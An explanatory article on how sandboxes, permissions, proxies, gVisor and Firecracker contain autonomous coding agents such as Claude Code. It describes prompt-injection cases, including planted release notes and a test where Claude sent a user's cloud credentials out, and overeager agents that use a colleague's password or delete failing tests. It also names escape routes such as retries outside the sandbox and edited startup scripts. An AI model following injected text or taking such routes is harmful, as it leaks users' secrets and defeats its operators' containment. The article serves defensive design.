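# Sandboxes and permissions for autonomous AI agents

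## What a sandbox and a permission each control

An autonomous AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it call tools, run code and act over many steps without a person directing each one. People use such agents to write software, run servers and answer email. Agents can also do damage, which their operators limit with sandboxes and permissions. A sandbox is an environment that limits what the code running inside it can read, change or contact. A permission is a rule about which operations the agent may carry out, and on what. Sandboxes and permissions stop different kinds of harm, although they overlap and people often treat them as one thing.

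Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test. A test is a small program that runs part of a larger program and checks the result. The agent runs the test and reads the error message, which points to a function that handles dates. It opens the file, sees that the function relies on an outside library, checks which version the project uses, and looks up the library's release notes on the web. A recent release changed how the library reads dates. The agent can now go back to the old version, rewrite the function, or edit the test if it decides the test is wrong. Nobody could have listed these steps in advance, because each one depended on what the agent found in the step before.

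*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that produces an agent's behaviour. The program around the model, called the runtime, sends it a list of messages containing the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which contains a tool's name and its arguments, such as the file to open or the command to run. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the list and sends the list back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches a limit on steps. A user can install a "skill", which is a written description of how to do a job, but the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and what else is in the list.

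Some of the variation comes from the model alone. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical runs, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 on average and the arguments 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, the scores fell to 0.79 and 0.52. The gap between the two scores is more useful than the exact figures, because the models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind today's. An operator can predict fairly well which tools an agent will use, but much less reliably which file, address or search term it will use them on, and the argument often determines whether a call does harm. Differing arguments did not predict failure at the task, but the scoring covered only whether the agent had done what the task required,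 not whether it had also acted on things it should have left alone.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that, for many jobs, the model write all the steps of a plan before it reads any outside data, and that a separate component carry them out. Text that the agent meets later then cannot add a step. This seems to suit a routine financial report, but it works poorly for fixing a failing test, because a plan written before the first error message can hardly contain more than "run the test, find the cause, fix it". Letting the agent revise its plan along the way solves that problem but brings back most of the unpredictability.

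### Three sources of harm

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic, sorts dangerous actions by their cause. Most of what follows falls under three of its categories.

An honest mistake happens when the agent misjudges what an action will affect. For example, the failing test writes to a database that the whole team uses, and the agent mistakes that database for a disposable copy and empties it.

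A prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, someone could add a line to a project's release notes telling any agent that reads them to send the project's configuration files to an outside address. The attack can work because the model receives the user's request and the text of the page in the same list of messages. Forbidding the agent to act on anything it reads would not be a workable remedy. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent relies on the same mechanism when it learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, as it has to do.

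The third cause is an agent pursuing its goal past the intended limits, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The test needs a service that rejects the agent's login, so the agent searches the disk, finds a colleague's password and uses it. The agent understood the task, and the test now passes. This is the hardest of the three causes to notice, because the steps look like ordinary problem-solving.

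Anthropic adds a fourth category, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not then see this in practice. The cause of an agent's harmful behavior makes little difference to the design of a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as an adversary with full control of everything inside the sandbox, and calls the reason for its hostility immaterial. That assumption is sensible for building a sandbox but less helpful for deciding what to put inside it, since an agent that makes an honest mistake will mostly do damage with access it was deliberately given.

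### Kernel, host and virtual machine

On its own, a program can only compute with what is in its memory. To open a file, send data over a network or start another program, it has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. Linux has roughly 340 system calls, according to *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's guide, and tens of millions of lines of code lie behind them. Everything an agent does on a computer, from reading an error message to editing a file, relies on system calls, so the kernel is an obvious place to set limits.

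A sandbox runs on a machine called the host, which it is meant to protect. The sandboxes that need the fewest computing resources rely on process isolation, in which the host's own kernel restricts which files a program can see and which system calls it can make. Containers, the standard packages in which companies run server software, work this way. The weakness of process isolation is that every permitted system call still runs the host kernel's code, so a flaw in that code may let the program escape, however carefully the operator wrote the rules.

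A virtual machine removes most of that exposure. It is a computer imitated in software, with its own kernel that handles system calls from the program inside. The host receives only simpler requests, such as reading a disk block, and the processor's hardware keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from the host's. To escape, an attacker needs a flaw in the software that runs the virtual machine or in the processor, and such flaws are rare. A microVM is a small virtual machine with few imitated devices, started for a single workload.

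Two other designs change what the code interacts with. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles a sandbox's system calls itself, so few of them reach the host's kernel. WebAssembly, a portable format for programs, has no system calls, and code in this format can reach only its own memory and the functions that the host supplies. Engineers call all of these designs "isolated", so the word conveys little unless the mechanism is also named. A sandbox escape occurs when code gains access that its sandbox was built to deny.

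### The host boundary and the network boundary

All of this concerns the boundary between the sandbox and the host machine. Prasakis, who built a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, distinguishes this boundary from a second one.

The host boundary separates the sandbox from the host machine. It protects the host's running programs and every file that the user has not shared with the sandbox. The danger comes only from inside the sandbox. An agent might install malware on the host or delete files unrelated to its task.

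The network boundary separates the sandbox from all other computers. It protects the data inside the sandbox, which a hostile or misled agent could send out, and it protects outsiders, whom the agent could attack. A connection that lets the agent send out stolen files can also bring in text meant to mislead it, such as poisoned release notes.

A strong host boundary does not make up for a weak network boundary. If the test-fixing agent runs in the best virtual machine available but has an open internet connection, the injected line about the configuration files can still cause it to leak secrets. The agent opens the files, which it is allowed to do, and sends them out without escaping the virtual machine or affecting the host. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* makes the same point about any code that can read secrets and reach the internet.

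The remedy is outbound network control, which means rules on which addresses the code may contact. The rules have to be kept outside the sandbox, because an agent with full control of the inside could otherwise rewrite them. They can also block legitimate work. The agent in the example needed a web page and perhaps a different version of a library, so a strict list of allowed addresses would have stopped it at the third or fourth step. A more generous list increases the risk of theft, since a site that accepts uploads can receive stolen files as easily as legitimate ones.

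The network boundary can stop the agent from sending files in the project folder elsewhere, but neither boundary stops it from damaging the folder. The user shares the folder with the sandbox because the agent must be able to change the code to repair it. Prasakis therefore records as an accepted risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything in the folder.

### Containment and permission

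A sandbox limits what an agent's code can reach, and permissions limit what the agent may do with the things it reaches. An agent can stay within both limits and still delete a failing test so that nothing fails any more. To prevent that, someone has to allow the agent to read the tests but not change them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. In one of its examples, an airline reservations clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list, but only for flights in that agent's charge. No virtual machine setting can express these limits, because they refer to passengers and flights, while a kernel controls access to files, memory and connections.

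*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives a definition that fits agents better. It defines a permission as a pair, one operation on one resource, and a grant as a decision that confers one or more such pairs. An agent's effective authority at a given moment is the set of all pairs it can bring about, whether directly or through a credential or a tool server (a program that carries out tool calls on the agent's behalf). A sandbox may not limit the authority that a credential gives. For example, if an agent holds a key to the company's cloud account, its request to delete a server leaves over a permitted connection to a permitted address. The cloud service accepts the key and deletes the server, even though the sandbox has worked as designed. Access through credentials or tools that somebody deliberately gave the agent is valid access, and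 a sandbox has no general way to tell its good uses from its bad ones.

The limits that could distinguish them look more like the airline's. A business-task boundary is a limit stated in terms of the work, such as which customer, what amount or which service, and enforced outside the model. Outside enforcement matters because the agent may not follow an instruction to leave the live database alone. Pirch and colleagues note that text the model reads later can override such an instruction.

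Containment and permission can overlap. Sharing the test folder as read-only, for example, is both a sandbox setting and a permission. But permissions cannot replace containment. If an agent can run any code on the host, a careful rule on its email tool achieves little, because the code can look for the mail password and send email without the tool.

### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much authority to give an agent is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. The principle applies to agents without change, and it covers all three sources of harm, since nobody can misuse access that the agent does not have.

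It is hard to determine in advance which permissions are necessary for an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that the developer of a conventional application knows what the program is for and can declare its permissions in advance, and anyone who doubts the list can examine the code. An agent has no fixed code to examine, and the permissions it needs depend on a request in ordinary language that arrives only when the work starts. In their example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in a project's issue tracker saying that the work is done. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and needs no other access to the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) makes the general point that the same action can be legitimate under one task and excessive under another.

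An operator can avoid the problem by giving the agent broad permissions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that holds a common type of access key for GitHub, a service that stores software projects. The key gives it access to about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can reach. To summarise one project's open issues, the assistant needs only two read-only tools on that project. A key limited to those would be enough for this task but not for the next, fixing a failing build, which requires writing code. The task after that may involve another project. With the narrow key, the assistant has to keep stopping for an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action. Parkinson and colleagues expect that users will grant too much just to get on with the work.

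Operators also have to narrow permissions at several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes which tools the agent can see, whether the current step calls for the chosen tool, what arguments the agent passes to it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent gives any helper agent. An operator who restricts only the list of tools controls only the part of the agent's behaviour that is easiest to predict.

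*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out a set of permissions as soon as somebody assigns the work. A task-scoped permission is granted for one task, covers only the operations that task needs, and ends when the task does. Software seems to make it practical to set permissions this often, but it may not choose the right ones. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models, asked to predict the permissions for a task, left out some that the work required and granted others that were sensitive or went unused. Telling the models to be stricter would not fix both problems, because they would still leave out permissions the work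 requires.

Even a perfect reading of the request would leave out whatever the agent discovers later. For example, no one can tell from "Fix the failing test" whether the fault is in the code, the library or the test, or whether the agent should therefore be able to edit tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a scope that adjusts as the task evolves, with explicit authorisation for any increase. But the agent finds out what it needs by reading error messages, files and web pages, which may include material planted by an attacker. A request for more access might therefore come from the task or from the attacker, and Christodorescu and colleagues list the safe handling of such changes among the open problems. They observe that wiping the agent's memory before each change would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned about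 the task.

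## Claude Code and isolation at the level of the process

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on the programmer's own computer with the programmer's access to files, programs and the network. At launch, it could read files freely but had to prompt the user for approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and gave less attention to each one as they saw more.

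The 93% approval rate does not by itself prove that users are inattentive, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and a careful reviewer might approve nearly as much. The post does not count how many of the approved commands a careful reader would have refused, which one would need to know to distinguish care from habit. It shows that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have stopped checking each step and to watch the agent's general direction instead. Anthropic considers this fallible too, because the user has to notice when the agent drifts, and agents now write commands that are increasingly hard to read.

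In October 2025, Anthropic added a sandbox for shell commands to Claude Code. The user sets the limits once, and the agent works inside them without asking for approval. The sandbox uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the system, on macOS and bubblewrap, a small open-source tool, on Linux. Both isolate processes without starting a second operating system. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts*, its announcement of the sandbox, that sandboxing had cut approval prompts by 84% in internal use.

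The 84% figure measures the drop in permission prompts among Anthropic's own staff, not the harm avoided. Much of the drop follows from the design, since Claude Code can stop asking about commands that run in the sandbox, and the drop would be just as large if the sandbox leaked. The figure also doesn't show whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, though they may well do so.

OpenAI has built something similar for its coding agent, Codex. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes file and network limits and a network proxy for commands that Codex runs on the user's machine.

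### One command inside the sandbox

Suppose the agent with the failing test runs the project's whole test suite. The user has turned on the sandbox and chosen the mode in which sandboxed commands need no approval. The other mode applies the same limits but keeps the prompts. Claude Code first compares the command's text with the user's permission rules. A rule that forbids the command still blocks it, and a command that would delete a critical folder still produces a prompt. The test command triggers neither check, so it starts.

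By default, the tests can now read almost every file on the computer, but they can write only to the project folder, any folders the user has added and a temporary folder. Even inside the project folder, they cannot change some files, including Claude Code's settings, the scripts that run when a terminal opens, and the scripts that the version-tracking tool git runs automatically. Anthropic protects these files because a command that could edit them could give itself more permissions or plant code that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox.

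A test suite usually starts other programs, which might include a compiler, a small database and scripts from a dozen outside libraries. Each of these child processes inherits the sandbox's limits from the process that started it and cannot remove them. Permission rules work less well here because Claude Code applies them to the text of the command before anything runs, and that text is the same whatever the tests contain. The operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running programs, so the limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic puts it.

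Next, one of the tests tries to download a file, but it has no direct route to the network. On Linux the command runs in its own network namespace, which has no link to the outside, and on macOS Seatbelt blocks nearly every connection. Traffic leaves through a proxy, a program that forwards traffic for other programs. The proxy runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox, and checks the requested hostname against a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. It also refuses an allowed name that leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, such as the one cloud servers use to fetch information about themselves.

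Some programs ignore the proxy, including most database clients, which so cannot connect even to a host on the list. This errs on the side of safety, but it gives users a reason to run such programs outside the sandbox, where they have no limits.

A sandboxed command that tries to write to a closed folder receives an ordinary error, such as "Operation not permitted", and usually fails. If it tries to reach an unlisted host, the connection normally waits while Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent instead lists the hosts it needs alongside the command, and a classifier (a second model that screens actions) reviews the command and hosts together. Approval covers only that command. A company can also turn off the user prompts, so that the proxy rejects every unlisted host.

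The agent sees the error and may retry the command outside the sandbox. Anthropic allows this because some tools cannot work under the sandbox's limits. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user, approval from the classifier, or no approval at all. An existing rule that allows the command also covers the retry, so a user who once allowed a download tool may also have allowed it to run outside the sandbox.

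This brings back the problem of the 93% at the point where a careless click does the most harm. Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. An overeager agent might also ask for a retry and give a sincere and convincing reason. The user can disable the retry with a single setting, but then commands that can't run in the sandbox will fail.

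### Namespaces, seccomp, Landlock and containers

On Linux, bubblewrap isolates processes mainly through namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that all programs on a machine usually share, such as the folder tree, the network connections or the list of running programs. For the test suite, bubblewrap builds a folder tree in which the project folder is writable and nearly everything else is read-only. The tests also get a network namespace with nothing attached to it, so a program that bypasses the proxy cannot send its data out.

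Creating such namespaces normally requires administrator rights. An ordinary user can get around this with a user namespace, inside which a process counts as an administrator but has no administrator power over the host. This carries a risk, because the process can then use parts of the kernel that ordinary programs could not otherwise reach. The Linux distribution Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces by default since release 24.04, so the user has to grant bubblewrap an exception before Claude Code's sandbox will start there.

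Seccomp filters system calls. Before the kernel carries out a call, seccomp checks the call's number and simple arguments against a list that the program accepted earlier. It can block a whole kind of call, but it cannot tell one file from another because it receives only the memory address of a file's name, not the name itself. Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, the channels through which programs on one machine communicate. Blocking them matters because some sockets give access to very powerful programs. Anthropic warns that access to the socket of Docker, a common program for running containers, amounts to access to the host.

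Landlock, part of Linux since 2021, lets a program without special rights limit file access for itself and every process it later starts. The program specifies which kinds of access to restrict and lists the folders where it still needs each kind. The kernel then blocks those kinds of access everywhere else. Newer versions can also restrict some network connections. Landlock leaves the folder tree as it is and rejects forbidden operations when the program attempts them, whereas a namespace can hide a folder altogether. Bubblewrap restricts file access with namespaces, which a sandbox can combine with Landlock.

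Seatbelt is more like Landlock than like a namespace, because the macOS kernel checks each operation against a list of rules when a program attempts it. Anthropic's guide to isolation options, *Choose a sandbox environment*, describes how to put all of Claude Code, not only its shell commands, behind the same kind of boundary. Because macOS checks operations as they happen, its built-in protection of sensitive files then extends to projects that the agent downloads during the session. On Linux, the software lists the protected files once, at the start, so files created later are not on the list. Anthropic therefore advises Linux users to review whatever an unattended session has created.

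Containers combine several of these parts. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes, the standard tools for running containers, use a program called runc to assemble them (CNCF, *runc container breakout vulnerabilities*, 2025). Runc sets up the contained program's namespaces, folders and control groups, which cap its memory and processor time, before the program starts (Oleyarsh, *New Vulnerabilities in runC Allow Container Escape*, 2025). Docker normally adds a seccomp filter.

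For an agent, the most useful difference between a container and Claude Code's sandbox is which files it starts with. A container has its own files, so the programmer's passwords are absent unless somebody shares the folder that holds them. Claude Code's sandbox gives the agent the programmer's real computer but stops it from changing most of it. The sandbox is quicker to set up, and the programmer's tools are already installed, but the agent can also read many files unrelated to its task.

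### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Without network limits, an injected instruction can make the agent send out the programmer's private keys as easily as the configuration files in the earlier example. The agent can read most of the computer by default, so only the network limit keeps it from sending those files out.

If the sandbox limits network access but not file access, a command cannot contact an attacker directly, but it can add a line to a script that runs whenever the programmer opens a terminal. The next terminal runs that line outside the sandbox, with the programmer's full access to the network. The command can also edit Claude Code's settings to widen its own permissions for the next run. Anthropic offers a setting that turns off only the file limits. Claude Code ignores that setting when it comes from a project's own files, so that nobody can turn off the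 limits by sending a programmer a doctored project.

An exception to either the filesystem or the network restrictions can therefore undo the other. Someone who makes an extra folder writable to get a tool to run may also have given the agent network access, if a program outside the sandbox later runs files from that folder. This is part of what Anthropic means when it calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured.

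### Keeping credentials outside

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The company's defences in the model could not help much, because they are meant to catch actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the request came from the user.

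Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outbound traffic hold in such a case. But the sandbox's default settings would have only partly blocked the attack. A sandboxed command can read the credentials file unless someone has listed it as forbidden, and Claude Code has no built-in list of such files. The outside address would have been new, so with prompts on, Claude Code would have asked the employee who had just fallen for the email to approve the connection.

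Keeping credentials out of the sandbox prevents them from leaking from it, whether through a user's carelessness, an attack or a workaround the agent devises. Blocking the credentials file is the simplest way to do this, but it also stops the agent's tools from logging in. Claude Code therefore also offers masking, in which the command receives a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real credential in outgoing requests to approved hosts only. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to do this, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, masking a credentials *file* just blocks it.

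Claude Code on the web, Anthropic's hosted version, isolates the agent further. The agent works in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, with a limited credential that is valid only for a special git proxy. When the agent sends changes to GitHub, the proxy checks the credential and what the agent is doing, such as whether the changes go to the branch (a separate line of work in a project) that the user configured. Anthropic explains that the proxy attaches the real login only after these checks.

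Masking prevents theft of the key but not misuse of the access it gives, because the proxy supplies the real key for harmful requests too. The git proxy can prevent some misuse because it checks the operation as well as the destination. This makes it partly a permission system, and developers had to write it specifically for git.

### What the sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, blocking reads of a folder in the sandbox does not stop the built-in tool from reading it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. A user who wants to block all access to a folder needs both a sandbox rule and a permission rule.

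Tool servers on the user's machine also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands the user sets to run automatically at certain moments. When Claude operates the screen and mouse, it uses the real desktop. Because of these gaps, Anthropic does not consider the shell sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap isolation used for shell commands.

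Even then, some risk comes from the software that sets up the boundary. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let Claude Code act on a project's contents before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Limiting later shell commands would not have prevented this. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it processes a project's settings.

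The sandbox is also off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless another setting makes it stop. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. Docker does not work in the sandbox, so users have to exempt Docker commands from it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier replaces approval prompts by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the classifier missed about 17% of overeager actions and wrongly blocked around 0.4% of harmless commands. The company describes it as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one. The sandbox is off by default, however, so users on these plans who change neither setting have the classifier but no sandbox.

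By default, the proxy allows or blocks requests by hostname and does not inspect encrypted traffic, which is most of what programs send. Data can therefore still leave through allowed sites that accept uploads. Anthropic gives the example of GitHub, which programmers can hardly avoid allowing. The program making the request also supplies the hostname, so hostile code may be able to give an allowed name and reach a different host. A company can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but that proxy has to do all the filtering, because Claude Code's lists of allowed and blocked domains do not apply to traffic that passes through it.

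### One kernel for host and sandbox

Process isolation with Bubblewrap, Seatbelt or ordinary containers depends on the host's kernel, and no setting removes that weakness. Containers also rely on additional software that can fail, such as runc. On 5 November 2025, Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, announced three vulnerabilities in runc on behalf of its maintainers. Each could lead to a full breakout from a container and scored 7.3 out of 10 for severity. Sarai adds that this score rates the flaws for runc itself and would probably be much higher for a system such as Docker or Kubernetes. Claude Code's shell sandbox does not use runc, so these flaws concern agents that people run in containers.

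Flaws in the Linux kernel affect both. On 30 April 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026) alerted companies to CVE-2026-31431. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8 and lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has listed it among flaws that attackers are exploiting (The Hacker News, 2026). An older kernel flaw, also scored 7.8, allows escape from a container to the host. Linux's developers fixed it in 2022, but attackers have been using it against unpatched machines, according to CSA Singapore's alert *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel*. The *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker*, kept by a UW–Madison security team, had nine entries for 2026 by 7 July. All nine had working demonstration code available publicly, and the team marked two as exploited.

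Any one sandbox is in less danger than these numbers suggest, because a confined program can exploit a flaw only if it can reach the faulty code. A strict seccomp filter blocks access to much of the kernel, but Claude Code's optional filter targets Unix sockets, so it leaves most of the kernel exposed. All nine entries had patches, which protect people who install them promptly.

Anthropic writes that across its own products, the standard components held and the flaws appeared in the software it had built around them. This is somewhat reassuring for a programmer who runs an agent on one laptop and keeps it updated. Even so, Anthropic uses gVisor, a user-space kernel, rather than an ordinary container to run code for users of its claude.ai chat service, and it gives Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, a virtual machine. A separate kernel does not remove the risk either, since one of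 the nine entries in the university's list is a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines.

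## Firecracker and virtual machines for each agent session

*The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (Wiederhake, 2026) lists two more kernel flaws from 2026 that allow escape from a container, one of which had been in Linux since 2011. A patch can fix such a flaw only after somebody has found it. The alternative is to give the agent's code a different kernel to call, which puts most flaws in the host's kernel out of its reach.

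### gVisor, a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

gVisor, Google's user-space kernel, reimplements most of Linux's system calls, needs no special rights on the host and runs as a separate copy for each sandbox, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a guide to a service that uses it. When one of the agent's tests opens a file, gVisor still has to ask the host's kernel for the data on the disk, but it makes far fewer kinds of request than the programs inside it do.

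A container can't limit its requests to the host's kernel as tightly as gVisor does. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), cites a count of 224 system calls that a typical Ubuntu installation needs to run without problems. Blocking many of them in a container breaks ordinary software, but allowing them exposes the kernel code that handles them. gVisor can offer these calls to the tests without passing them on to the host's kernel. To escape, an attacker would normally need a flaw in gVisor and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses.

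gVisor slows programs down because every system call goes through another program. A test suite that opens thousands of small files will slow down more than a long calculation, which makes few system calls. gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely enough for programs to run as they normally would, and Google Cloud warns that it works well with many applications but not all. It can run programs that use a graphics processor (GPU), but it does not protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's GPU driver.

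Anthropic runs claude.ai code inside gVisor on its own servers, with a file system that lasts for one session and no access to the user's computer. The sandbox therefore protects Anthropic's systems and keeps users from harming one another. Anthropic spent most of its review effort on the newer software around gVisor, because skilled attackers had been testing gVisor itself for years.

### How Firecracker builds a virtual machine

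gVisor is a halfway design: the sandbox gets its own kernel, but that kernel is one more program on the host. Firecracker gives the sandbox a whole virtual machine. AWS built it for Lambda, a service that runs small programs for its customers on demand. At first, Lambda separated one customer's programs from each other with containers and separated customers with full virtual machines. Agache and colleagues found this unsatisfactory, because containers forced a choice between security and compatibility, and fixed-size virtual machines were hard to fill efficiently. Lambda has used Firecracker since 2018, and AWS now counts more than 15 trillion Lambda runs a month on it.

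Modern processors can run a second operating system, called the guest, directly on the chip while confining it to memory that the host has set aside. Linux controls this feature through KVM. Most of the guest's instructions run at nearly full speed. When an operation requires the host, such as a write to the guest's disk, the processor stops the guest and returns control to the host.

The guest kernel can offer the test suite every Linux feature because Firecracker is designed to treat that kernel as untrusted. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in it gains full control of a disposable machine but no new rights on the host.

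The virtual machine monitor is an ordinary program on the host that supplies the guest with devices, such as a disk and a network card, by imitating them in software. The usual choice, QEMU, can imitate more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw that a guest could exploit. Firecracker replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines written in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. In 2020 it imitated only network cards, disks, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. AWS gave guests a disk image instead of shared folders because file system code is large and complex, and the engineers wanted to keep guests away from the host's copy of it.

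The last layer is a jail around the monitor, in case a guest takes it over. A small program called the jailer starts with administrator rights. As antiTree's *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (2026) explains, the jailer sets up a restricted folder tree, namespaces and resource limits, then gives up those rights and becomes the Firecracker process. In the 2020 version, that process could make only 24 different system calls and 30 kinds of device request, most of the latter for running the virtual machine. Its folder tree held little beyond the Firecracker program and the files that one microVM needed.

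Firecracker also relies on process isolation, but puts it around the monitor instead of the agent. Process isolation suits the monitor much better, because the monitor is a small, fixed program and engineers can list in advance the system calls it needs.

### Start time and memory

In 2020, Agache and colleagues reported that a Firecracker microVM started an application in less than 125 milliseconds and used about 3 MB of memory beyond what the guest received, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. The start time depended on a stripped-down guest. Ubuntu's standard kernel took another 900 milliseconds in the same set-up, partly because it searched for old devices that Firecracker doesn't emulate.

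Firecracker's current documentation still lists a startup time under 125 milliseconds, memory overhead under 5 MiB per microVM, up to 150 new microVMs per second on each host, and five emulated devices. The developers seem to treat these figures as limits to stay within, since new measurements would probably differ after six years.

Low memory overhead was important for Lambda, where a program may need only 128 MB. QEMU's overhead would more than double that, while Firecracker's adds about 2%. For an agent that needs 4 GB to build and test a large project, even QEMU's overhead is only about 3%. Firecracker's 125-millisecond start time also matters less for agents, because a session may last for hours and the model often takes seconds to reply, but it would matter if an operator wanted a fresh machine for every command. AWS avoids making requests wait for a microVM to start by keeping spares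 running. The number of spares it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the start time, so at 125 milliseconds one spare covers eight requests per second.

Slow disk access may be the more noticeable drawback for a coding agent. In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest completed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of over 340,000. A limit like that would slow a test suite that reads many small files. Agache and colleagues expected to fix this, and the figure is weak evidence of Firecracker's disk speed today.

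An agent session also spends much of its time waiting for a person. In June 2026, AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which give each user or session a Firecracker machine that keeps its memory and disk. AWS pauses the machine when the user steps away, can preserve its state for up to eight hours, and does not charge for computing during the pause. This setup isolates sessions from each other, but anything that an injected instruction plants in the machine survives until the session ends and can affect later tasks in that session.

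### From the guest to the host

Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent run hostile code inside a Firecracker microVM. The code may exploit a flaw in the guest's kernel to take over the guest and read everything there. To go further, it must exploit a flaw in the monitor, perhaps in the 1,400 or so lines that imitate a disk. That would give it control of a process on the host, but one that can access hardly any files and make very few system calls. To get past those limits, it would need another flaw, either in the jail or in the part of the host's kernel that those calls reach.

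antiTree describes a flaw in how the jailer handled files while it still had administrator rights. The flaw affected only machines with ARM processors, and AWS has patched it.

The host's kernel is the greater worry. KVM is part of that kernel and deals with the guest directly, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in KVM can skip most of the steps above. Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* reports an escape from a Firecracker guest to full control of the host through the host's Linux kernel. The jail is little help against a compromised kernel, because the kernel enforces the jail. Agache and colleagues chose to use Linux's existing components for scheduling, memory and disk access rather than write their own, and acknowledged that this left more code to trust. A microVM still exposes far less of that code than a container does, but its operator has to patch the host just as promptly.

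Guests on the same host also share a processor, so a program in one guest can sometimes infer a neighbour's secrets from small effects on shared hardware, such as how long its own memory accesses take. The program can do this without escaping the sandbox, even if the monitor and jail both work perfectly. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all such attacks. They recommend several measures, including turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at the same time, as AWS does for Lambda.

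This matters most in the cloud, where strangers' programs run side by side. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, servers rented by different customers never share a core's threads or its fastest caches. When researchers published the L1TF Reloaded attack, AWS told customers that it did not put their data on Nitro servers at risk. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* presents a further defence, which is to formally verify the Nitro hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among virtual machines. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof is much stronger evidence than testing, but only for the properties in the specification.

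### Docker Sandboxes

Cloud companies isolate agents' code in different ways. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Google offers gVisor, Microsoft's Azure virtual machines, AWS Firecracker, and Cloudflare containers. InfoQ also says AWS's sessions share no resources, which is too strong if two of them run on the same physical machine.

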